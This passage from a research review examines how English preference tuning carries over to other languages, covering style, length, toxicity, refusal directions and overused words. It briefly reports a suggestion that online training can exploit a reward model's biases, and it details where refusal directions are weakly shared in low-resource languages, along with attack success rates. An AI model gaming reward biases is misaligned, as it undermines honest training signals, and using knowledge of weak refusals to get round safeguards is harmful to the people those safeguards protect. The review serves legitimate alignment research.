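| German | 3.7% | 10.2% | 6.5 |
| Spanish | 6.3% | 11.3% | 5.0 |

This experiment also used DPO, yet 61% to 86% of the English gain appeared in the other languages, so Aya's small gain cannot be a general property of DPO. Aya had already been through good multilingual SFT, whereas this Llama model was weak in all four languages and had more room to improve.

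These two models were only the starting point. The main idea was to use the English-tuned model to grade answers in other languages, by means of the implicit reward, the score $s(y)$ from the DPO loss. This is $\beta$ times the change that tuning made to an answer's log-probability, so it is positive if tuning made the answer more likely and negative if tuning made it less likely. Researchers can compute it for a Spanish answer even if all the training pairs were English, since both models assign a probability to any text. Yang and colleagues used it in three steps:

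1. They translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had the English-tuned model write ten answers to each prompt in each language, including English.
2. To score a Spanish answer, they gave both models the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to reply only in Spanish. They computed the answer's implicit reward and subtracted a penalty $\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is its length and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.
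3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a new preference pair. They trained the model on the pairs from all five languages, then repeated the whole procedure once.

Suppose two Spanish answers have log-probabilities of −60 and −55 under the SFT model and −52 and −54 under the English-tuned one. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.8 and 0.1. Before the length penalty, the first answer scores higher, even though the SFT model was much more likely to write the second. The score measures how much tuning changed an answer's log-probability, not how fluent or probable the answer is.

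The average length-controlled win rate rose from 12.3% to 16.5% after one round and 18.2% after two. In a check by GPT-4o on 100 pairs per language, the rankings were right for about 65% of the non-English pairs. Using the prompt in its own language instead of English reduced this to 56%, and translating the answer into English before scoring reduced it to 47%, no better than guessing. When Yang and colleagues trained on the rankings of translated answers, results worsened in every language except English.

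They suspect that translation distorts the meaning of answers. Translation may also cause a second problem, because the implicit reward depends on an answer's exact words and translation replaces all of them. The score then partly measures how tuning changed the probability of the translator's phrasing, which may differ more between two translations than the original answers differ in quality.

Direct scoring worked, so some of what Llama learned from English pairs applies to Spanish or Russian wording. Rhetorical habits could also carry over indirectly. If English tuning made the model favour a construction in Spanish too, the procedure would tend to choose Spanish answers that contain it, and the next round of training on Spanish pairs would reinforce it. Yang and colleagues did not check for any such construction.

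The effect also varies with how capable the model is in the language. In a separate run, two rounds raised the ordinary win rate from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, likewise found substantial transfer between languages, but less to low-resource ones such as Swahili and Telugu. The gains in that study, however, were in problem solving rather than style.

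### English judgements of a model's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tuned two multilingual chat models, EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters and a version of Aya with 3 billion. They used a separate reward model, which was built on a multilingual model but trained only on English preferences. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model being tuned then wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language, and the reward model scored them.

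Zhang and colleagues used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one. As the rejected one, they used the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score. Earlier work in English had found that this gives better results than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer.

DPO depends only on which of two answers is ranked higher. If the reward model scored every Danish answer three points too low, it would still put two Danish answers to the same prompt in the right order. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why an English-trained reward model can be good enough, provided it ranks answers consistently within each language.

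Two LLM judges compared the tuned models' responses to open-ended prompts with those of the original models. The figures are length-controlled win rates after joint training on all seven languages. Ties count as half a win, so a rate above 50% is an improvement.

| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | Aya, Qwen judge | Aya, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 53.7% |
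| French | 58.3% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| Spanish | 57.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| German | 56.8% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| English | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 47.4% |
| Italian | 54.5% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Danish | 53.8% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 49.3% |

EuroLLM improved in every language under both judges, but the language with the largest gain differed between them. Aya's gains were much smaller under the Magistral judge, with slight declines in English and Danish.

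On EuroEval, a set of tests of reading, knowledge and grammar, the same DPO training changed EuroLLM's scores by between −1.3 and +1.2 points. SFT on the translated example answers lowered them by 3.8 to 9.9 points. SFT also lowered scores in languages outside the training data, by 5.7 points in Norwegian, 8.2 in Portuguese and 5.2 in Swedish, while DPO raised all three by half a point or less. SFT therefore had larger effects across languages than preference tuning did here. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO, which may explain part of the difference.

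In the main experiment, the model trained on its own Danish or Dutch answers, so only the reward model's judgement was transferred across languages. But Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM on its English answers alone and tested it in the six other languages. EuroEval scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points, with an average gain of 0.4. Training separately on each target language gave an average gain of 0.9, but that advantage came entirely from Italian, which had only three test sets. Without Italian, English data did slightly better, with an average gain of 0.6 against 0.3. These tests mostly have fixed answers, so the scores are weak evidence about style.

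In the joint training data, the chosen and rejected answers could be in different languages. Zhang and colleagues also tried writing the prompt in the language of the chosen answer, the language of the rejected answer, or a random one of the seven languages. Matching the chosen answer gave small gains in five languages and no change in Dutch. Matching the rejected answer lowered scores in six languages, by 4.7 points in French. Italian was again the exception. Its score fell 1.3 points when the prompt matched the chosen answer and rose 7.3 when it matched the rejected one, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the small number of Italian tests.

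The decline makes sense because DPO raises the probability of everything in the chosen answer, including its language. If a French prompt comes with a chosen answer in German and a rejected one in French, training also rewards answering French questions in German.

The experiment also complicates Aya's result about online training. On Danish tests, offline DPO raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while an online version stayed within 0.2 points of the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training can exploit the reward model's biases. But they tried only one online method in one language, with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, so it remains open whether online training generally carries over better.

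### Why a win rate cannot identify a trait

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on accuracy, length, layout, tone and much else. A simple model of this, leaving ties aside, is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

where $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the tuned model's answer, $\Delta_k$ is the change in trait $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the judge gives to that trait. An experiment that reports only win rates gives a value for $P$, and infinitely many combinations of changes and weights would produce the same value. Length control removes one trait from the sum and leaves the rest.

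One possible change is that the model answers in the right language more often. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured how often models do this. When the prompt was in Spanish, 98% of answers by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct had every line in Spanish. The figure was 89% for French, 77% for Russian and 31% for German. Yang and colleagues report that the same model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 33% in Spanish, 25% in French, and 9% in both Russian and German. The two studies used different prompts, but the German win rate probably reflects many answers in English. A method that fixed this would raise the German win rate sharply without changing how the model writes German.

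A habit can also spread without visibly changing the win rate. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was slightly less likely to choose an English answer that contained "not X but Y", with an odds ratio of 0.94. Suppose a judge had the same slight bias against the construction in Turkish, and English tuning added it to half of the model's Turkish answers. Between otherwise equal answers, the one with the construction would win 48.5% of the time. The overall win rate would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, too little for most of these experiments to detect, although a Turkish reader would easily notice the construction in half of the answers.

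### Length, questions and personality

The cleanest result for a named trait, answer length, is a side measurement by Yang and colleagues. Across English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, the average answer from the English-DPO version of Llama 3 was 89% longer than from the SFT version. They do not break the figure down by language, but English alone is unlikely to explain it. If answers in the five languages had started out equally long and only the English ones had grown, the English answers would have become more than five times as long.

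Answers kept getting longer when the English-tuned model graded answers in all five languages. One round without the length penalty made them another 46% longer, and even with the penalty they grew by 19%. So English preference tuning probably made the model more long-winded in other languages, and its implicit reward then scored longer answers higher there too. A model can repeat a favourite phrase more times in a longer answer, even if the phrase's rate per thousand words doesn't change.

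Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, aimed to replace a chat model's long, reassuring replies with very short Socratic questions. If a user promises to start exercising on Monday, for example, the model might reply "How many days?" Malíčková used SFT on 1,458 conversational pairs, then DPO on 440 preference pairs. The test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with ten scenarios in each of seven languages.

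| Language | Replies ending in a question | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 4.1 |
| English | 30% | 4.8 |
| French | 20% | 5.3 |
| Italian | 10% | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0% | 3.2 |
| German | 0% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0% | 5.8 |

Replies became short in every language, down from an average of more than 18 words in the original model, but the Socratic questions appeared in only four. Malíčková concludes that brevity transfers readily between languages and that whether Socratic questioning transfers depends on the language, perhaps because of how the model divides words into tokens.

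The figures for questions are too weak to support that explanation. With ten scenarios, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. In a second test, which counted a question at any point in a longer exchange, the German rate was nearly 48%. More importantly, the source language of the training was Slovak, and the model asked no questions in Slovak in the first test, so the habit cannot have carried over from Slovak in any straightforward sense. Malíčková also describes the training corpus as multilingual in places, so its exact language mix is unclear.

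DPO may have done little to teach the model to ask questions. After SFT alone, 21.4% of replies ended in a question, and the average reply was 95 words long. After DPO, the question rates for five types of scenario ranged from 12% to 32%, with an unweighted average of 21.6%, while replies shrank to about three words. If those figures are comparable, preference tuning changed only reply length, which also changed in all seven languages. The preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones and asked questions more often, so a model need not learn two traits rewarded by the same pairs, or carry them over to other languages, to the same degree.

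In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested transfer from English to other languages, but they used SFT. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on English dialogues that expressed a high or low level of one personality trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each level. They subtracted the original model's parameters from those of each trained copy to get a "personality vector", which records the changes made by training. They added these vectors to Korean and Chinese versions of the same Llama model, without further training.

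To measure the effect, they put a 44-item personality questionnaire to the models as an interview and had a GPT model score the replies from 1 to 5. The results for extraversion were as follows:

| Model | With high-extraversion training or vector | Unchanged | With low-extraversion training or vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, trained directly | 4.48 | 2.80 | 1.95 |
| Korean, vector added | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
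| Chinese, vector added | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

High extraversion carried over well, raising the score by 1.3 points in Korean and 1.5 in Chinese, against 1.7 in English. Low extraversion barely carried over, lowering the score by 0.85 points in English but only 0.15 in Korean and 0.12 in Chinese. The Korean and Chinese effects were smaller even though Sun and colleagues had multiplied the vectors by 1.4 for those models. They conclude that the vectors encode underlying traits rather than English expressions. The high extraversion scores fit that conclusion, but the near absence of an effect for low extraversion does not.

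*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It found that the internal pattern separating a model's normal assistant manner from role-play is only partly the same across languages. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the pattern's similarity to the English one ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish.

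Neither experiment cleanly tests whether English preference tuning changes style in other languages. Malíčková used preference tuning, but in Slovak. Sun and colleagues tuned in English but used SFT, which earlier work had found better than DPO at instilling personality. Their Korean and Chinese tests measured how the models answered questions about themselves.

The two Llama 3 versions that Yang and colleagues started from would allow a better test, because both are public and they differ only by DPO on English pairs. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 tended to rate English answers higher when they contained "not only X but Y" (odds ratio 1.39), so researchers could count the Spanish equivalent, "no solo X sino Y", in answers from both versions. More directly, they could write pairs of Spanish answers that differ only in this construction and compute each answer's implicit reward, which measures how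 much English tuning changed its probability. If the answer with "no solo" consistently had the higher reward, the preference for the construction would have carried over from English into Spanish.

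## What toxicity and refusal show about the mechanism

A chat model uses one set of parameters for every language, but some parts of the model could be active mainly for English and others mainly for Spanish. English tuning would then change Spanish very little. Research on toxic language and refusal provides the best evidence on how separate the languages are, because researchers have measured both behaviours in many languages and looked inside the models for the cause.

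### Where languages meet inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations, which the next layer updates. Each list is a vector, and researchers usually compare the directions of two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

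*When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes an account that several research groups have proposed. In this account, the model maps the input language into a space of shared concepts, works with those concepts, and then maps the result into the output language.

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) found that representations of other languages match English ones best in the middle layers, and that Spanish and German match better than Hindi and Thai. To test whether the match affects behaviour, they took 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. They reran the Italian versions, replacing one token's activations at a single layer with those from the English version. At layer 14 of 32, this corrected 69% of the answers. The English activations might have supplied only the letter of the right answer, so they repeated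 the test with unrelated English questions that had the same answer letter. For 41% of the questions, only the matching English question worked. The model could therefore use the meaning of an English text while processing an Italian one.

These shared representations often resemble English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, converted activations from inside several models into the words they most resembled. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but the small words *du* and *le* did not appear first in English. How often English appears depends on the model. When the output was Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, which was trained mainly in English, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, which covers 23 languages.

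Schut and colleagues also nudged models towards a topic by adding a "steering vector" to their activations. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the language the model was writing. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, but each also had a part specific to its language.

The sharing is incomplete, and researchers disagree about where in the network language-specific information is located. Many studies place it mainly in the first and last layers, whereas *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) places it throughout the network. *When Meanings Meet* notes that researchers know little about how shared concepts develop during pretraining.

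### A linear toy model of carry-over

The following illustrative model is far simpler than a real network. Each answer is represented by a vector of features, and $d$ is the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected one's. The model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one by a margin $m = \theta \cdot d$, where $\theta$ is its parameter vector, and ranks the chosen answer higher with probability $\sigma(m)$. All English pairs differ along one direction, $d_{\text{en}}$, and all pairs in language $L$ differ along another, $d_L$.

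Training uses only the English pairs, with the loss $-\log\sigma(\theta\cdot d_{\text{en}})$, which has the same form as the DPO loss. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{en}})\,d_{\text{en}}$$

The margin in $L$ depends on the same parameters, so it changes too:

$$\Delta m_L = d_L\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{en}})\,(d_{\text{en}}\cdot d_L)$$

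The last bracket is the inner product of the two directions, which equals their lengths multiplied together and then by their cosine. Dividing by the change in the English margin gives the share of the English effect that reaches $L$:

$$\frac{\Delta m_L}{\Delta m_{\text{en}}} = \frac{|d_L|}{|d_{\text{en}}|}\,\cos(d_{\text{en}}, d_L)$$

Let $\theta$ start at zero, so that the model has no preference in either language, and train until the English margin reaches 2. If the two vectors are equally long, the model ends up as follows:

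| Cosine between the English direction and that of $L$ | Margin in $L$ | Probability of ranking the chosen answer higher in $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (English itself) | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |

With a cosine of 0.8, language $L$ gets most of the effect without any training pairs of its own. With a cosine of 0.2 the effect is weak, and with a negative cosine English training pushes $L$ in the opposite direction. The similarities Yoo and colleagues measured for the assistant persona cover much of the range from 0 to 1.

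The length of $d_L$ matters too. If the cosine is 0.8 but $d_L$ is only half as long as $d_{\text{en}}$, the probability in $L$ reaches just 69%. The model then makes the same distinction in both languages, but more weakly in $L$.

The cosine can also express how much of a preference concerns meaning and how much concerns wording. Suppose that each difference vector has length 1 and combines a shared part $c$ with a part specific to its language, $e$ for English and $\ell$ for $L$, and that $c$, $e$ and $\ell$ are perpendicular unit vectors:

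$$d_{\text{en}} = \sqrt{s}\,c + \sqrt{1-s}\,e \qquad d_L = \sqrt{s}\,c + \sqrt{1-s}\,\ell$$

Their inner product is then $s$. The cosine is 0.8 for a preference that is 80% about a shared meaning and 0.2 for one that is 80% about the exact English wording.

Real networks are not linear, but the same rule holds approximately for a small training step if the gradients of the two languages' losses replace the difference vectors. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, derive this rule for training a model to refuse harmful requests. They checked it indirectly by comparing how neurons respond to harmful and harmless text in English and in other languages. Among neurons involved in refusal in both languages, the cosine similarity with English was positive for every language in all three models they tested, and usually larger for languages with more pretraining text. Choosing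 neurons that matter in both languages favours a positive result, but random sets of the same number of neurons scored much lower.

### English pairs that made other languages less toxic

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran an experiment similar to the toy model. They used DPO to tune six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation as the rejected answer and a harmless one as the chosen answer. They then tested the models in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt, and Perspective, an automatic scoring service, rated them. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

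| Model | Parameters | Before English DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

English alone cannot explain these averages, because one language out of 17 can lower the average by at most 6 percentage points, and the smallest drop was 34 points. The result is also easier to interpret than a higher win rate, because the pairs concerned only toxicity.

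The larger models improved less, probably because of how Li and colleagues trained them. To save memory, they trained only small modules added to each model, which had less than 2% as many parameters as the model itself. The smaller BLOOM also stayed more toxic when they trained it this way than when they trained all its parameters.

English tuning also made the larger models' text more repetitive. In Aya's continuations, the proportion of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.66 on average across the languages, again too large a drop to come from English alone. The two BLOOM models showed no such drop. Li and colleagues connect the decline with earlier findings that preference tuning in English pushes models towards a particular style. Their measure shows that phrasing became less varied, but it doesn't identify any phrase that became more common.

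### The neurons behind the effect

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined mGPT's neurons. Each layer contains a block that adds the following to a token's activations $x$:

$$\sum_j g(k_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

Here $k_j$ is neuron $j$'s key vector, which determines what the neuron responds to, and $v_j$ is its value vector, which determines what the neuron contributes when it responds. The function $g$ turns the inner product of the key and the activations into the strength of the response. If Korean and English insults produce similar activations, the same neuron will respond to both.

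Li and colleagues found the relevant neurons in three steps:

1. They trained a simple classifier on English comments labelled toxic or harmless. Its weights form a vector that points towards toxicity.
2. They ranked mGPT's value vectors by their cosine with that vector and kept the top 100.
3. They kept those that were active on average while mGPT continued the English test prompts. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons.

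Many of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages at once. One raises the probability of "corrupt" and "propaganda", as well as the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda and the German *Politiker*. The keys are also multilingual, since the neurons responded to toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages.

Li and colleagues then changed the neurons' activations by hand. Turning down all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model continue harmless openings with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After English DPO, the average activation of the 36 neurons had fallen in every language, which fits the view that training worked by suppressing them.

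However, the search started from English comments, so it could not have found neurons that produce toxicity only in another language, such as Korean. Such neurons might explain why Korean improved less. Li and colleagues also found no clear toxic theme for at least a dozen of the 36 value vectors, and they analyzed neurons only in mGPT, which is small by current standards.

### Predicting which languages benefit

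If English training acts through shared representations, it should help most in the languages that a model represents most like English. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval. They took 200 prompts available in every language and matched each non-English version to the English prompt with the closest representation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of matches that were correct translations.

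Toxicity fell more in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation across languages was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the smaller and larger BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. Squared, these correlations mean that retrieval accuracy accounts for roughly 35% to 61% of the variation between languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

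This correlation can't separate the effect of shared representations from the effects of other factors that tend to accompany them. The languages with high retrieval accuracy are mostly related to English and written in the Latin alphabet, and the four that improved least also had the least pretraining text in mGPT. Czech is the most informative of the four because it is Indo-European and uses the Latin alphabet. Its weak result suggests that a shortage of pretraining text can limit transfer by itself.

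With other methods, too, transfer depends on how similarly the model represents the languages. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that a steering vector works better in languages whose representations resemble those of the language it came from. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that fine-tuning on limited data to reduce toxicity in some languages also effectively reduced it in others, especially those with similar representations.

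But shared representations don't guarantee transfer with every method. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested knowledge editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's stored knowledge. Edits made with English data mostly failed to protect the model against the same attacks in other languages. The main exception was one editing method applied to Qwen2 7B. An edit may change how the model handles particular English text without changing the representations that other languages use, so evidence from DPO may not apply to other kinds of training.

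### Refusal and the limits of a shared direction

Researchers can summarise refusal by a single vector, the average of a model's activations for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) computed this refusal direction in 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel in languages where the models reliably refused harmful requests, and a direction found in English, German, Chinese or Thai also influenced refusals in the other languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the models often failed to refuse and directions from other languages had less effect on refusals.

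Refusals were less reliable outside English, even though the directions were parallel, because the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. In the toy model, this resembles a $d_L$ that points the right way but is too short.

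Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Belarusian's refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one and carried over to other languages. Bashkir's was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them, with a cosine of about −0.01. Neither Bashkir's nor Tajik's direction reliably influenced refusals in any language. The silhouette scores followed the same order, with 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that languages share the refusal direction to different degrees.

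Two directions can have a cosine near zero at one layer and still be similar at another. Bashkir's direction matched the English one better at later layers, and Tajik's at earlier ones. The English direction also had some effect in both languages, whereas Tajik's had only a partial effect in English and Bashkir's had almost none. The study covers a single model, and no native speaker checked the machine-translated prompts.

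Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct the translations for four African languages. They then measured the cosine between each language's refusal direction and the English one at layer 16 of three models:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Hausa | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
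| Swahili | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Twi | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Most of these values are below even the toy model's low case of 0.2. Oppong and colleagues also report how much of the English direction each language retains, which is the toy model's ratio of lengths multiplied by the cosine. Swahili in Llama retained 27%, because its cosine was 0.46 and its vector was about 0.6 times as long as the English one. No other combination of language and model reached 10%. Swahili's cosine differs between Llama and Mistral, so the cosine depends on the model as well as on the two languages.

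All three studies examined finished chat models. Developers may have trained those models to refuse in several languages, so a shared direction doesn't prove that English training caused the refusals in other languages. Miao and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained part of Gemma 2 9B on safe English answers to harmful requests and measured how often such requests still succeeded, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. The average success rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on one benchmark and from 12.3% to 3.9% on another. English had started at only 1.0% and 2.5%, so most of the improvement must have come from the other four languages. Adding translated examples reduced the rates further, to 0.2% and 2.3%. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so this is evidence that English safety training carries over, but not evidence about preference tuning.

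### From clear meanings to figures of speech

Toxicity and refusal are favourable cases for carry-over because they are nearly binary and depend on meanings that speakers of any language can recognise. A threat, for example, is recognisable in both Hindi and Dutch despite their different word orders. A figure of speech such as "not X but Y" combines a meaning, the rejection of one idea in favour of another, with a word pattern that differs between languages. In the toy model, only the meaning belongs to the shared part.

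The training signal is also much weaker for style. Every pair Li and colleagues used trained the model against toxicity, whereas ordinary preference data favours a phrase only slightly. In the earlier calculation for HelpSteer3, the preference for "rather than" could multiply the odds of using the phrase by 8.6. In the toy model, with vectors of equal length, the odds of using its counterpart in another language would rise by a factor of 5.6 at a cosine of 0.8, and by a factor of 1.5 at a cosine of 0.2. Readers would notice the larger increase, but a small study could easily miss the smaller one.

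The best evidence on how models share style across languages concerns informal language. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences that use words such as "fire" in either a literal or a slang sense. Because the same words appear in both the literal and the slang sentences, a model cannot identify slang from vocabulary alone. The researchers passed the activations of Gemma 2 9B through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each language, they then listed the 100 features whose activity increased most in slang.

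Nine features appeared on all three lists at one of the two layers studied, and 10 did at the other. At each layer, about 30 features appeared on two lists and about 210 on only one. The overlap is small but real, since randomly relabelled data produced an average of 0.74 features common to all three lists and never more than 7. The English list shared about 20 of its 100 features with the Russian list and 15 with the Hebrew list. If every feature counted equally, those overlaps would correspond to cosines of about 0.20 and 0.15, close to the toy model's low case.

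Yet when Kialy and colleagues strengthened or weakened this small core of shared features, the model's writing became more or less formal in the three original languages and in six others, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. English tuning that acted on those features could therefore make a model more formal in many languages, just as adding an English-derived vector made the Korean and Chinese Llama models more extraverted. But the study doesn't show whether preference tuning acts on these features, because Kialy and colleagues changed them directly, in a single model, and did no tuning.

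The results for sentiment are more mixed. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared vectors built from one language with vectors that combined several. The combined vectors helped Gemma 3 fairly consistently, but lowered Qwen 3's success rate by more than 5%. The study attributes the difference to Qwen's focus on Chinese and English. An English habit might therefore carry over into other languages in one model but not in another, even if both were trained on the same preference data.

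Single words may also carry over more easily than constructions. Schut and colleagues found that in Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often pass through an English-like form before appearing in the output language, while prepositions and articles seldom do. A preference for a content word such as "underscore" could therefore plausibly carry over into French or German, but the route is less obvious for a construction held together by small words such as "not", "but" and "than". However, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that grammatical concepts have shared representations even across very different languages, and *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) cites evidence that some internal mechanisms are shared as well. A model might thus carry over the general pattern of denying one thing to assert another, and express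 it in whatever way is normal in Mandarin or Czech.

Punctuation habits could spread from English to other languages without any shared concept. If a model uses the same token for the em dash in English and French, English training that makes this token more likely adjusts output parameters that the model also uses for French.

None of these studies measured the cosine for a rhetorical figure, but word counts can still test the mechanism. If it is right, habits defined by meaning, such as flattery and hedging, should carry over more readily than fixed phrases, and both kinds should be stronger in languages that the model represents much like English. Shared representations would be a poor explanation if a model overused the counterpart of an English phrase as much in Korean as in Spanish, despite representing Korean much less like English.

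## Favoured words in other languages

Favoured words are the easiest habit to count across many languages. If English tuning has shaped a model's vocabulary in other languages, the model may have carried over particular meanings, so that it overuses the Spanish or Korean counterparts of "emphasize" and "crucial". Or it may have carried over a general preference for sounding careful and learned, which it would express in each language's own formal vocabulary. A study of news in 34 languages fits the first possibility, while a study of Korean journal abstracts argues for the second.

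### Continuing news sentences in 34 languages

Juzek compared how a model and journalists finish the same news sentences, using up to 100,000 sentences per language. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each request to continue a sentence was written in that sentence's language.

Because the two samples are the same size, the log ratio already worked out for "emphasize", called the log prevalence ratio (LPR), reduces to

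$$\text{LPR}(w) = \log\frac{c_M(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}}{c_H(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}}$$

where $c_M(w)$ and $c_H(w)$ are the numbers of model and human continuations that contain the word $w$. The added halves matter for words that the journalists never used. "Additionally" appeared in 421 model continuations and no human ones, which gives $\log(421.5/0.5) = 6.74$. It therefore tops the English list, ahead of "emphasize" at 5.75, although the model used "emphasize" 12 times as often.

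Juzek took the 200 highest-ranked nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language, translated them into English and looked for recurring meanings. Verbs such as "emphasize", "stress" and "highlight" were on the lists of 24 languages, nouns such as "importance" on 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" on 18. Sorting Juzek's entries by region shows that the overlap is mostly European:

| Meaning | All 34 languages | 21 European languages and Afrikaans | 12 other languages |
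|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasize, stress, highlight | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Importance, significance, priority | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Innovative, groundbreaking | 18 | 15 | 3 |

Icelandic, Japanese, Korean, Kyrgyz, Marathi and Tamil had no entry for any of the three meanings.

Chance is unlikely to explain why 24 of the 34 languages have an "emphasize" verb in their top 200. About 3,900 English words occurred often enough to be ranked, so a place in the top 200 is fairly selective. If each language had three such verbs, each with a one-in-fifteen chance of making the list, about six of the 34 languages would have at least one on it. The true excess over chance is probably smaller than this suggests, because Juzek chose the meanings after seeing the lists and defined them broadly. German *modern* counts as "innovative", for example, and a Hindi word for "priority" counts as "importance".

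Models tend to represent European languages more like English, so carry-over through shared representations would produce roughly this regional pattern. The language doesn't have to be related to English, since Estonian is unrelated and has all three meanings on its list. Another possible explanation is that European newspapers share more phrasing with English-language news than Korean or Tamil newspapers do. Juzek also warns that software identifies words less reliably in languages such as Korean and Persian.

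A habit may therefore exist even where an entry is missing. For *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Ahron Lee had GPT-4o mini write abstracts in Korean, and 35% of them used the verb for "emphasize", compared with 4% of human abstracts from 2019.

Juzek also measured the overlap without relying on human judgements of meaning, using a multilingual embedding model. The model turns words into vectors, and words with similar meanings in different languages should have vectors with a high cosine similarity. For each of the top 20 English words, Juzek found the closest match among the 200 overused words of each other language. The average similarity was 0.730, compared with 0.668 for randomly chosen English words of the same parts of speech (p = 0.006) and 0.657 for 20 common words that the language model used about as often as journalists did.

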